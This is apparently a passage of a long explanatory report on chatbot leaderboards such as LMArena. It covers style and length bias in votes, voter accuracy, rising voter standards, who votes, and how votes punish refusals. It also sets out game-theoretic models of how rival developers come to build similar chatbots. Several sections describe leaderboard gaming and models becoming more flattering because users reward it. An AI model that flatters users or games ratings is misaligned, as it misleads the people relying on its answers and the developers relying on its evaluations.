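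In the French votes, models that used more bold text, headings and lists also had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This may be because better models organize their answers well, or because voters overrate any model that uses this formatting. More votes of the same kind won't settle the question, because the same developers shape both the quality and the formatting of a model's answers.

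Researchers could settle much of this by showing the same answer to some voters with bold text and headings and to others without, then comparing how often it won. LMSYS in 2024 and Zilinskas and colleagues in 2026 both called for randomized tests of this kind. Until someone runs them on a large scale, the French team's advice to publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side seems sensible. Readers can then see how much a model's rank depends on how its answers are formatted, and judge whether that matters for their work.

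### Whether voters notice mistakes

Surge AI made the harshest claim about accuracy after it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells evaluations by people it recruits and pays, so it has a commercial interest in persuading AI companies that volunteers do the job badly.

Its two examples show that voters sometimes reward errors, but they are too few to show how often. In one, the winning answer claimed that a round 9-inch cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area, and the losing answer had pointed out the difference. In the other, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

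The 52% figure is harder to interpret, because Surge AI does not explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or what counted as disagreement. If the reviewers had to pick the better of two answers, random votes would have disagreed with them about half the time, so Arena's voters would have done no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with Caoui's finding that voters favour models with high scores on tests of knowledge. The figure would be much less alarming if disagreement included cases where the voter chose one answer and the reviewer called a tie, or if many of the votes concerned matters of taste.

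Chiang and colleagues reported far more agreement in their 2024 paper on Arena's method. They asked experts to check a sample of battles carefully, using a search engine where necessary. Voters agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. But the study came from Arena's own researchers, and every battle in the sample matched GPT-4 Turbo against a weaker model, so the winner was often obvious. Today's leading models are much closer in quality, and their mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

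Surge AI also claims that voters skim for two seconds, but it offers no measurements of reading time. It claims that emoji are among the easiest ways to gain rank, but the evidence for this is weak, since LMArena found no benefit and the French study found only a small one. Surge AI's claim about length has much better support.

A controlled study outside Arena gives some support to Surge AI's concern. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had a language model write answers with deliberate flaws, then asked crowd workers, experts and other language models to compare them. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Because the flaws were planted, the study gives more direct evidence than a regression does that judges can overlook errors in fluent text. It does not show how often Arena's voters overlook errors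 when they write their own prompts and may already know the subject.

### Voters who became harder to please

Voters' standards can also change while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses only battles between fixed models, such as dated versions that a company had promised not to alter, so any change in the verdicts on a given pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the way the site ran.

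The share of voters who chose "both are bad" for the same pair of chatbots rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Chen and colleagues still found an increase after accounting for the difficulty and language of the prompts, and also within periods when the site's design did not change.

Individual voters became harsher over time, as far as the researchers could track them by network address. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones from their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one battle did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests that expectations rose gradually.

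Voters' standards rose roughly as fast as the models improved. An average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles at the end of the period, compared with 19.4% at the start.

Their choices between two answers were steadier. Throughout 2024, the stronger model won about two thirds of decisive votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* also reports that style coefficients were fairly stable over time. Developers can therefore use last year's votes to predict which of two answers people are likely to prefer, but those votes are a poor guide to whether people would still find either answer acceptable.

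Rising standards can still affect scores. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of decisive votes, and Arena counts all other votes as draws. If 70% of votes are decisive, the stronger model leads by about 83 points. If voters become less satisfied and only 56% of votes are decisive, the lead shrinks to about 66 points, even though the stronger model still wins two thirds of them. Scores near the top could bunch together partly for this reason, even if the models became no more alike.

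Chen and colleagues' data can't confirm that each company's progress raises the standard for all the others, although the researchers favour an explanation of this kind. The quality of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew over the same months would fit the data just as well. For example, voters may have learned to read more closely instead of expecting more. The votes also end in August 2024, before most of the models now on the leaderboard existed.

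### From voters' tastes to developers' choices

None of these analyses can show that developers trained their models to suit the voters. Each vote compares two finished answers, and a model can have a popular style for reasons unrelated to Arena. LMArena noticed in 2025 that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, but the developers may have been following their own customers' tastes.

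Caoui found that different companies' models changed in different ways. Answers from OpenAI and Google became more assertive over time, as one would expect if those companies were responding to voters who dislike hesitation, while Anthropic's stayed about as assertive as before. OpenAI's answers also became easier to read, but Anthropic's became more complex. Complex language wins votes in coding and loses them in practical guidance, so companies that studied the same votes could have drawn different lessons, depending on which users they wanted most.

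Arena's switch to style control could help show whether developers favored long answers to raise their displayed rank or to suit their customers. Once Arena stopped rewarding length, a developer that cared mainly about its displayed rank would have had less reason to favor long answers, while one that followed its customers' tastes would have had no reason to change. Researchers could compare the length of each developer's answers before and after the switch, but they would first need to know when each developer learned of it.

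## Whose tastes and values the votes record

A developer that tunes its chatbot to win votes on Arena is serving the people who happen to vote there. If those people have unusual tastes, rival companies share an unusual target.

### Who votes

In its *FAQ*, Arena describes its voters as "a diverse global community" of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. It does not give the size of any of these groups. Voters volunteer and stay anonymous, so their votes can't be sorted by age, sex or occupation. The description suggests that people who work with AI or follow it closely are overrepresented, but not by how much.

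The language of the conversations is better documented. By January 2024, LMSYS had gathered about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Chinese made up 5%, and no other language, including Russian, reached 2%. The English share then fell quickly, and Singh and colleagues put it at 56.5% of prompts by January 2025.

*Search Arena* (2025), a study of a separate leaderboard for chatbots that search the web, used internet addresses to place 11,650 users in 136 countries. The United States had 18.7% of them, Russia 9.9%, Germany 5.9% and China 5.5%. English made up 56.4% of the prompts and Russian 11.4%. People who want a chatbot to search the web may differ from those who use the main site, and an internet address can give the wrong country. Still, the study placed more than four-fifths of the users outside the United States, so they are hardly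 a sample of American consumers.

The ranking can change with the mix of languages voters use, because speakers of different languages sometimes prefer different models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examined about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found pairs of models whose order reversed between languages such as English, Russian, Chinese and Polish.

In an invented example, English-speaking voters choose model A over model B 55% of the time, and everyone else chooses A 40% of the time. With the mix of languages from January 2024, A wins about 51.5% of the votes and leads by about 11 rating points. With the mix from January 2025, A wins 48.5% and trails by about 11 rating points, although neither the models nor anyone's tastes have changed.

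### One score for voters who disagree

Voters can also disagree within a language, and some care more than others. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer model A, while 40 strongly prefer model B. These are their invented ratings out of ten:

| Voters | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 7 | 6 |
| 40 people | 2 | 9 |
| Average of all 100 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

A wins 60% of the votes and leads by about 70 points, even though B has the higher average rating. While both models exist, everyone can use their favourite, and average satisfaction is 7.8. If B's developer responds to the score by making B identical to A, the average falls to 5.0.

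The same 70-point lead could come from voters who all have the same tastes, if each likes the two models about equally and picks A for six prompts in ten. Losing B would then matter little to them. The vote totals look the same in both cases, and Arena usually has only one person's vote on any pair of answers.

Researchers can more easily tell disagreement from indifference when many people judge the same answers. Infinity-Chat, a 2025 collection of open-ended questions, includes judgments from 25 people on each item, and they often disagreed. For a request such as a poem or a gift idea, a single vote may therefore depend more on who votes than on the quality of the answers.

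### A ranking with room for minorities

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy from the theory of elections. In its example, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry model produces the majority's order, so a user from the minority who tries the top three models gets the three they like least.

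A second hypothetical population, with ten equal groups, produces exactly the same result for every pair of models. In this population everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three suits everybody. Pairwise results therefore can't show whether a ranking leaves a large group without a model it likes. To find out, a leaderboard's operators need to know which choices came from the same person.

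Haghtalab and colleagues test a ranking by a condition called local stability. It applies to the top k models, for every value of k, and to any model x outside them:

share of users who prefer x to all of the top k ≤ 1/k

The ranking in the example fails because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, and the limit for a top three is one third. A top three of a, b and f would pass because it includes every user's favourite.

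The method builds such a ranking by choosing models in rounds. After each round, it looks for users whom the chosen models serve badly and uses those users' preferences to choose the next models. A model that 40% of people love and 60% dislike could rank high this way, which would give its developer a reason to keep it different from other models.

The team tested the method on simulated users derived from 2025 Arena votes. They took the top 20 models and treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users who rank the models similarly. When users within a group agreed closely, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and the top five. With more variation within groups, it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it always passed. The new rankings passed every time. Because the groups represent kinds of prompt, the simulation is better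 evidence that one ranking can neglect some tasks than that it neglects some people.

The method's mathematical guarantee is much weaker than its performance in the simulation. For a single list of k models, the proof limits the neglected group to about 16/k of users. For a top ten, that limit is about 160% of users, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee for a full ranking is even looser.

Arena would also have to change how it collects votes. The method requires more comparisons from each user as the list gets longer, and some of them must be chosen based on the user's earlier answers. LMSYS's early figures work out to an average of fewer than three votes per user.

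### How much voters differ from one another

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates how widely tastes vary among Arena's English-language voters. Its statistical model gives each user a weight for accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features, and finds the spread of weights that best explains about 115,000 votes. The average user prefers an answer with a table to an otherwise identical one 54% of the time. Yet an estimated 42% of users prefer the answer without the table, and an estimated 46% dislike emoji.

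The researchers then drew 1,000 simulated users from these estimates and let different systems choose among ten models' answers to real Arena prompts. They compared each choice with the answer from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user:

| What the system knows | Win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| The prompt and all ten answers | 54% |
| The user's tastes, with one model for all that user's prompts | 55% |
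| The user's tastes, the prompt and all ten answers | 65% |

For 53% of the simulated users, the best single model was not Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the share is similar among real users, the top place on a leaderboard is a poor guide for most individuals.

The same study also replaced the ten models with ten separate answers from Gemini alone. A system that didn't know the user's tastes did slightly worse with the ten models than with the ten Gemini answers, winning 48% of the time. A system that knew the user's tastes did better with the ten models, winning 55%. Using different models therefore helped only when the system could match them to users' tastes. Arena's overall score represents the average voter, so developers gain little in the ranking by making a model that suits a minority.

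Similar models can still give users different experiences. When the researchers described a user's tastes in Gemini's instructions, the new answer beat Gemini's ordinary one 68% of the time. Much of this gain depended on how much users valued links. One adaptable chatbot could replace some of the variety between companies' chatbots, at least in style.

The estimates probably overstate lasting differences between people. The statistical model treats every battle as independent and doesn't track individual voters, so it can't distinguish two people with opposite tastes from one person who wants a table one day and a paragraph the next. The win rates are also predictions, since nobody voted on the systems' choices.

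### Rankings from other voters

If Arena's voters were very unusual, a different group of people should rank the models very differently. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) built a leaderboard called HUMAINE from a more balanced sample. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a company that finds paid research participants. They work for Prolific, which stands to gain if developers come to distrust volunteers' votes.

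Participants chose their own topics and sent at least three messages to two anonymous chatbots. They then picked an overall winner and compared the chatbots on four narrower qualities. HUMAINE's statistical model estimates each chatbot's general strength, as Arena's does, and adjusts it for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. It weights those adjustments by census figures to estimate what the two countries' populations would prefer.

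Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 28 models in the balanced sample, and it had also led among Arena's volunteers in April 2025. Further down, the order depended on who was judging. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

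Some of this movement is due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone would not explain why ranks changed about twice as much with age as with politics or ethnicity. If Arena's voters are younger than the general public, which is plausible but unconfirmed, its ranking could favour models that older people like less.

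HUMAINE's participants also asked different questions. They sought information in nearly three quarters of their conversations and technical assistance in only 2.4%, and health was the most common subject. Zilinskas and colleagues used a rough keyword count to class about 7% of Compar:IA battles as requests for code. Arena's enthusiasts and developers probably ask for more technical help than either group.

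Zilinskas and colleagues compared the site's rankings with Arena's for 49 models that appeared on both in July 2026. The unadjusted rankings had a correlation of 0.79, which implies that the sites would order roughly four in five pairs of models the same way. When both rankings were adjusted for formatting, the correlation was 0.81.

Language does not seem to explain the remaining disagreement. Compar:IA's unadjusted ranking correlated no better with Arena's ranking for French prompts than with its overall ranking (0.78 across 40 models). But the French-prompt ranking is based on fewer votes, and chance errors in it would lower the correlation. Compar:IA also lets some users choose which models to compare.

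A correlation near 0.8 allows large differences in individual ranks, but it also means that a developer who does well with one group of voters will usually do well with the other. Some of the pressure on developers may therefore come from tastes that most chatbot users share. The target would change less than one might expect if French citizens replaced Arena's volunteers, or if Arena were abolished and companies studied their own customers instead.

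### How voters treat refusals

The clearest evidence that the votes reflect values comes from requests that some chatbots refuse. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a program to classify the answers in 49,938 older Arena battles, each with a single prompt. The program distinguishes refusals from warnings, where the chatbot expresses a reservation but still does the task. It agreed with Pasch's own labels 88% of the time.

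| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a warning about technical limits | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal on technical grounds | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, but answers with an ethical warning did as well as ordinary ones. Voters apparently did not mind a chatbot raising a moral concern as long as it did what they had asked. Pasch also found that voters were more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had said.

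Ethical refusals also lost more often than technical ones. This could mean that people resent moral judgment from a machine, but the prompts also differ. A chatbot that admits it can't look up today's gold price may be facing a rival that has invented one, which some voters will notice, whereas a chatbot that declines to write a sexual story usually faces a rival that has written it.

Refusals are rare, but they can still affect a close ranking. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals earned 28.5% of the available credit and ordinary answers earned 51.5%. If refusing explains that whole gap, a model that refuses one extra prompt in twenty loses a little over one percentage point of credit, or about 8 points of Arena score. In November 2026, that would have lowered a model by about three places near the top of the text leaderboard. Today's models may refuse more or less often than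 those in Pasch's data.

Movva and colleagues also found that voters disliked refusals, in an analysis that left out mathematics, coding and other prompts with objectively correct answers. Refusing lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature they found in Arena's votes. Avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14 points, even in battles where neither model had refused.

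They also recalculated the scores after reversing the votes in which people had preferred unsafe content to a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. These shifts overstate how much refusals lower scores on the real leaderboard. Reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, which moves a score about twice as far as ignoring the vote, and refusals are more common once the mathematics and coding prompts are removed. But the shifts do show that companies with stricter policies ranked lower because of them.

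The voter pool is only part of the explanation. Movva and colleagues found that Anthropic's paid annotators had the opposite preference in HH-RLHF, where engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Those annotators judged answers as a job, whereas an Arena voter judging a refusal has just had their own request refused. Anyone else the answer might harm has no vote. Even a perfectly representative voter pool might vote against refusals under those conditions.

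Different policies on refusals can also help smaller competitors. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena votes to model how people choose between chatbots for safe and risky prompts. Proprietary models gave better answers overall but refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for the risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that if every developer had to follow the same policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models. Their estimate assumes the law requires a common policy, but votes against refusals could also push companies towards a common, more permissive policy.

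### Politics, accuracy and flattery

There is much less evidence about other values. Pasch's counts imply that between 2.7% and 5.3% of the battles contained an ethical refusal, depending on how often both chatbots refused. That is only a rough guide to the number of risky requests, because chatbots answer some dangerous prompts and refuse some harmless ones. For politics, the best figure comes from France, where at least 2,500 of Compar:IA's roughly 137,000 decisive votes, or about 2%, concerned politics and government. Neither figure is safe to apply to Arena's present users, and neither covers religion or everyday moral advice.

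Most conversations may give people little chance to compare chatbots' values. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but an overall tie only 10% of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe, or that ordinary conversation does not reveal differences in safety. Either way, people usually chose an overall winner for other reasons.

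Voters reward accuracy, though less than one might hope. *The Value of Personalization* used a language model to grade the accuracy of Arena answers out of ten. It estimates that, with style held equal, the average user picks an answer graded 7 over one graded 3 about 73% of the time, but picks one graded 10 over one graded 7 only 57% of the time. It also estimates that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. Grading errors may explain some of this apparent indifference, since a second language model often disagreed with the first about middling answers.

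The evidence on flattery is weaker still. In the same estimates, a positive tone raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to only about 51%, and a tentative one lowers it to about 47.5%. These effects are small, but they don't measure flattery directly, since an answer can cheerfully tell someone they are wrong or endorse a foolish plan in a neutral tone. To measure flattery itself, researchers would need to use prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief, then compare votes for answers that correct it with votes for answers that agree.

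A chatbot trained on votes can also learn values that no voter intended. In Community Alignment, a dataset of paid annotators' choices, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasizing environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The annotators probably preferred other answers because sustainability had nothing to do with what they had asked. But a reward model trained on those choices could learn to penalize environmental concerns in any answer, including answers to people who care about them.

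Something similar could happen with praise on Arena. A voter who shares a first short story can prefer the kinder of two reviews without wanting chatbots to withhold criticism from everyone. Training on many such votes could still produce a chatbot that does this, and a company that wanted franker reviews would have to correct for it.

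## Theory: when a shared ranking makes competitors alike

Developers who see the same votes may respond differently, because they vary in what they can build cheaply and who else they want to please. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, use game theory to work out when a shared evaluation gives rivals a reason to build similar models.

### A contest over several skills

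Each developer in the game decides how much to invest in each of several skills, such as coding and creative writing. Its production function turns those investments into skill levels, written θ. In each category, the chance of beating a rival follows the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the gap between the two skill levels. Developer i then receives:

payoff of i = average over rivals j of [ Σ_k w_k σ(θ_i,k − θ_j,k) ] − c(i's total investment)

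The weight w_k is the importance of category k and is the same for every developer. The cost c is in the same units as the win rate, so a cost of 0.1 cancels ten percentage points of wins.

Raman and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own investments. An equilibrium exists if the returns on investment diminish fast enough. They compare developers' capability profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two developers have their skills in the same proportions and 0 if they have no skill in common. Two developers can therefore have a similarity of 1 even if one is better at everything.

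If all developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they all build the same model. When they invest identically, they face the same problem, so the same choice is best for each. If the equilibrium is stable, small differences between production functions make the models only slightly less similar. The paper sets a limit on how far the similarity between two developers' models can fall below 1, and halving the difference between their production functions cuts that limit to about a quarter.

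The votes alone give two rivals no reason to differ. If A wins 70% of coding battles and B wins 30%, a small improvement in coding skill raises either one's win rate by the same amount, which is proportional to 0.7 × 0.3. The same skills are therefore worth most to both, and any reason to specialize has to come from the cost of developing those skills.

### Two specialists

The paper's main example has two developers and two equally weighted skills, such as coding and writing. A developer that invests x units in its stronger skill reaches a skill level of ln(1 + x). The same investment in its weaker skill gives a quarter as much. Each unit costs 1/18.

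In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its stronger skill and nothing in the other. The coding specialist leads by log 2 in coding and trails by log 2 in writing, so it wins two thirds of the coding battles and one third of the writing battles. Each developer wins half of all battles.

Neither can gain by investing differently. The return on a little more investment in a skill is the category's weight, times the product of the two win rates (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), times the rate at which the skill still grows with investment. For the stronger skill, this is ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18 per unit, which just covers the cost. For the weaker skill, it is ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36, or half the cost.

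Both developers would be better off if neither invested, because each would still win half the battles without spending anything. But either could then gain by investing alone, so both invest to stay level. This gives users better models and costs each developer 1/18.

Developers specialize less completely when investment is cheap. If the cost fell below 1/50 per unit, each developer would build up its stronger skill so far that investing in the weaker one would also become worthwhile. But their profiles would still differ. In this example, the similarity rises towards 8/17, or about 0.47, as the cost approaches zero.

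Raman and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if two developers' costs of improving each skill differ enough, their skill levels must differ in equilibrium. The difference may simply be that one developer is better overall.

### Different methods, similar models

Developers that work in very different ways can still end up with nearly the same profile. In the paper's counterexample, one skill has 65% of the weight and the other has 35%. Two developers can invest in the same two inputs, such as expert writers and automated exercises. The exercises mainly build the heavier skill for one developer, while the writers mainly build it for the other. Each invests only in the input that mainly builds the heavier skill for it, and their profiles have a similarity of 0.99999.

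These developers use different methods, but their strengths are more similar than they seem. Only total investment affects cost, so swapping the names of one developer's inputs changes nothing in the game. After the swap, their production functions look much alike. At best, the same investment gives 0.75 of the heavier skill or 0.50 of the lighter one at the first developer, and 0.70 or 0.60 at the second.

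Developers with different strengths would also converge if the ranking counted only one category, since nobody would invest in anything else. How alike they become therefore depends on Arena's mix of prompts as well as its voters' tastes.

### Closing the gap in overall level

Rivals can also become closer in strength without becoming more alike. Suppose the coding specialist has invested 99 units and the writing specialist only 9. Their skill levels are log 100 and log 10, a gap of 2.3. If each invests another 100 units in its own specialty, the levels rise to log 200 and log 110, and the gap shrinks to 0.6. The same investment helps the weaker developer more because its returns have diminished less, but the two models still have no skills in common.

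The paper's theorem about catching up does not quite describe developers with equal strength but different profiles. It assumes that developers keep improving in the categories where they trail, by an amount that grows with the gap, and concludes that the gaps in every category eventually vanish, which would give the developers the same profile. Distinct strengths can last only if some developers stop catching up in some categories. The paper's conditions that guarantee catching up also fail for the two specialists, because investing in coding does not improve their writing. The theory therefore allows equal strength with different profiles, which partly fits the paper's measurements on Arena data, but it does not show that competition will produce this pattern.

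### Paying developers in other ways

Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, find a stronger pull towards similar models. In their theory, a producer has a fixed budget of quality to divide among tasks. Users choose a model for each task and usually, but not always, pick the best one. In one of their examples, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks. The table adds what users would get from each choice a newcomer could make:

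| Newcomer's quality on the two tasks | Newcomer's average win rate | Total quality users receive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 27% | 9.5 |
| 8 and 0 | 48% | 12.8 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 17.0 |

A newcomer with 8 points wins more often by specializing, but one with 12 points wins more often by spreading its points evenly. Users do better with a specialist at either budget. A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so once a model almost always wins at one task, improving it further on that task barely raises its win rate. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a producer with a large enough budget does best by winning equally often on every task.

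Donahue and Raghavan propose a reward equal to a model's chance of being chosen multiplied by the quality of its answer. The specialist with 12 points would then earn 12.0 and the generalist 8.8. To use this reward, Arena would have to ask voters how good each answer is as well as which one they prefer. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge that unreliable ratings could be a problem.

Their result is starker than Raman and colleagues' because every producer can trade quality between tasks one for one, so none has a special strength. The two rewards also differ less when quality has a ceiling. In a simulation with 13 tasks and a maximum quality of 10, the new reward led a strong newcomer to score 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the other, while the ordinary win rate led it to score between about 6 and 10 on every task. A user who never needed the neglected task would hardly notice that the first model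 was a specialist.

Developers may care more about rank than about win rate, a model's average chance of being preferred. A Bradley–Terry ranking in effect orders models by win rate, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking*. But a small improvement always raises a model's win rate a little, while it changes the model's rank only if the model overtakes a rival.

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study developers who want a higher rank and can train specifically for a test. They show that an outcome can be stable only if nobody does this training. The developer in last place gains nothing from effort that leaves it last, so it makes none. The one above it can then stop too, and so on up the table. But if overtaking the next model takes less effort than the higher place is worth, someone will start again, so no outcome is stable and developers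 keep training for the test to gain or defend a place. The small gaps near the top of Arena make this kind of race plausible.

Their remedy is to give every model the same training for the test before ranking it. They tried this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on a common-sense test. At first, 18 extra training steps would have been enough to change the order. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the order would have taken 384,668 more, though that figure is extrapolated far beyond the training they ran. The remedy suits Arena less well, because training every model on the same votes would make the competing answers more alike, and companies would have to let Arena retrain their private models.

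### Why cheap, popular traits should converge first

Style traits such as a neat layout or friendly tone differ from coding skill in two ways that matter in Raman and colleagues' game. Any large developer can probably add them with about the same small effort, so none has an advantage, and they can help a model in every category at once. The game therefore implies that rivals will converge on these traits even if they keep different skills. This is an inference, because Raman and colleagues do not apply their game to style.

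Suppose the two specialists can also invest in style, and that a unit of style improves a specialist's answers in both categories by as much as a unit of its stronger skill improves them in one. In equilibrium, each invests three units in style and still one in its stronger skill. Both gain the same appeal from style, so the coding specialist still wins two thirds of the coding battles. But the overall appeal of its answers in coding and writing is now in the ratio 3 to 2, and its rival's is 2 to 3. The similarity between them rises from 0 to 0.92, although neither has gained skill in the other's specialty.

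Some evidence suggests that style takes little effort to change. Zuckerberg said that tuning Maverick for Arena was relatively easy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates that adding a description of a user's tastes to the prompt made the answers of all six models tested more appealing to that user, without any retraining.

The prediction also requires voters to agree on what they like. Length meets this condition best, since the same study estimates that only 9% of users prefer shorter answers. Its estimates also imply that about 41% prefer less bold text, and tastes in tables and emoji are similarly divided. Where voters are divided, the majority's preference still gives every developer the same target, but the reward for reaching it is smaller. A cheerful tone is also easy to add, but it wins so few extra votes that developers have little reason to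 adopt it for Arena.

Flattery may be another trait that is easy to add and that many users like, and style control does not adjust for it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared how often chatbots and people endorsed what users had done. It found that flattery was common across leading models and that users liked it. This fits the prediction, but companies might have built similarly flattering models by learning only from their own customers.

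### When developers have other reasons to differ

Raman and colleagues assume that developers care about their average win rate against all rivals. Hays, Li and colleagues point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that developers routinely enter models that will not rank high, even against their own existing ones. They suggest that a developer also benefits from having the best model in a particular class. A company selling a small, cheap model may not need to match the largest models' strengths. But its direct rivals face the same voters, so models within a class could still become alike.

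Customers outside Arena could matter even more. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) concludes that competition in the markets where people use AI may push developers to make models that differ from their competitors' models.

A variation on the earlier example shows how strong this effect could be. Two developers are equally good at coding and writing, and Arena gives both skills equal weight. If only Arena matters, they invest equally in both skills and build the same model. Now suppose half of each developer's reward comes from its own customers, who compare the two models as Arena's voters do. One developer's customers want only coding, and the other's want only writing. At the original cost of 1/18 per unit, each developer invests only in the skill its customers want, so the two models have no skill in common even though Arena still provides half the reward.

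Refusals test whether votes alone decide what developers do, because a company can win votes by making its chatbot refuse less, without giving it any new skill. If developers cared only about votes, they should all have adopted similarly permissive policies. But Movva and colleagues' recalculated scores showed that stricter policies lowered some companies' ranks, including Anthropic's. Anthropic presumably had reasons to refuse that mattered more to it than the lost votes.

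## How alike rival models are, and what explains it

In Raman and colleagues' game, rivals can converge or stay different, so researchers have to measure which has happened, and the answer depends on what they measure. Developers still have different strengths, but the available tests suggest that their chatbots write more alike than people do and lean the same way on many moral and political questions.

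### Skills

Raman and colleagues compared their theory with Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations, covering March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, and took each developer's highest-rated model at each date. They then subtracted the developer's overall level and the category's average from each category rating. The remainders make up the developer's capability profile, which is positive in categories where the developer does better than expected from its overall level.

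They then compared the profiles in pairs, on a scale from −1 (opposite strengths) to 1 (the same strengths). The average was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when they randomly shuffled the developers within each category. On average, then, two developers are no more alike in their strengths than expected by chance.

This is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems. The remainders in each category must sum to zero across developers, which forces the average similarity slightly below zero. With 20 equally specialized developers, the average would be −1/19, or about −0.053, whatever they had built. The subtraction also removes anything all the developers share. If every company had moved its effort from poetry to code, Arena's ratings could not show it, because they only measure how models compare with each other.

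The method shows that some developers share strengths. Google's and Meta's models do relatively well in creative writing and long conversations and relatively badly in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are stronger on long prompts and detailed instructions. IBM's and Microsoft's are stronger in mathematics, while NVIDIA's and Amazon's are stronger in coding and English. Arena's voters judge all these companies' models, but this has not led to one common profile of strengths and weaknesses.

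Some of the differences also last. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than its overall level predicted in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Cohere, for example, always did better than predicted at creative writing. But the developers' profiles became more pronounced at first and then flatter. The flattening is the best sign in these data that skills have begun to converge, though it is ambiguous because ratings also bunch together when voters reject both answers more often, as Chen and colleagues found they did in 2023 and 2024.

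Developers tend to catch up in categories where they have fallen behind. Raman and colleagues examined 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For every 10 points by which the old model had trailed the best rival in a category, the new model improved by an extra 4.8 points. Chance in the voting explains little of this. When the researchers split 116,257 battles into random halves and rated the same models on each half, chance produced an apparent gain of only about 1 point for every 10.

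A further test in the same paper separates each gap into the weakness of the developer's old model and the strength of its best rival. A weak old model predicted a large improvement, but a strong rival did not, which is evidence against the idea that companies study the leaderboard and chase whoever is ahead. The test also allows for each developer's usual level in each category, so part of the recovery may just be an ordinary model following an unusually poor one.

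Models have become much closer in overall strength. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place fell by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

Customers have also spread out across more developers. Raman and colleagues found this in records from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The effective number of developers used there rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, by a count that gives little weight to developers with few customers. Raman and colleagues suggest that this could be an encouraging sign of many competitive models with distinct strengths, but customers would also spread out if the models were interchangeable and each customer chose the cheapest that day. The researchers do not claim that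 Arena, or shared evaluation in general, caused any of these changes.

### Wording and ideas

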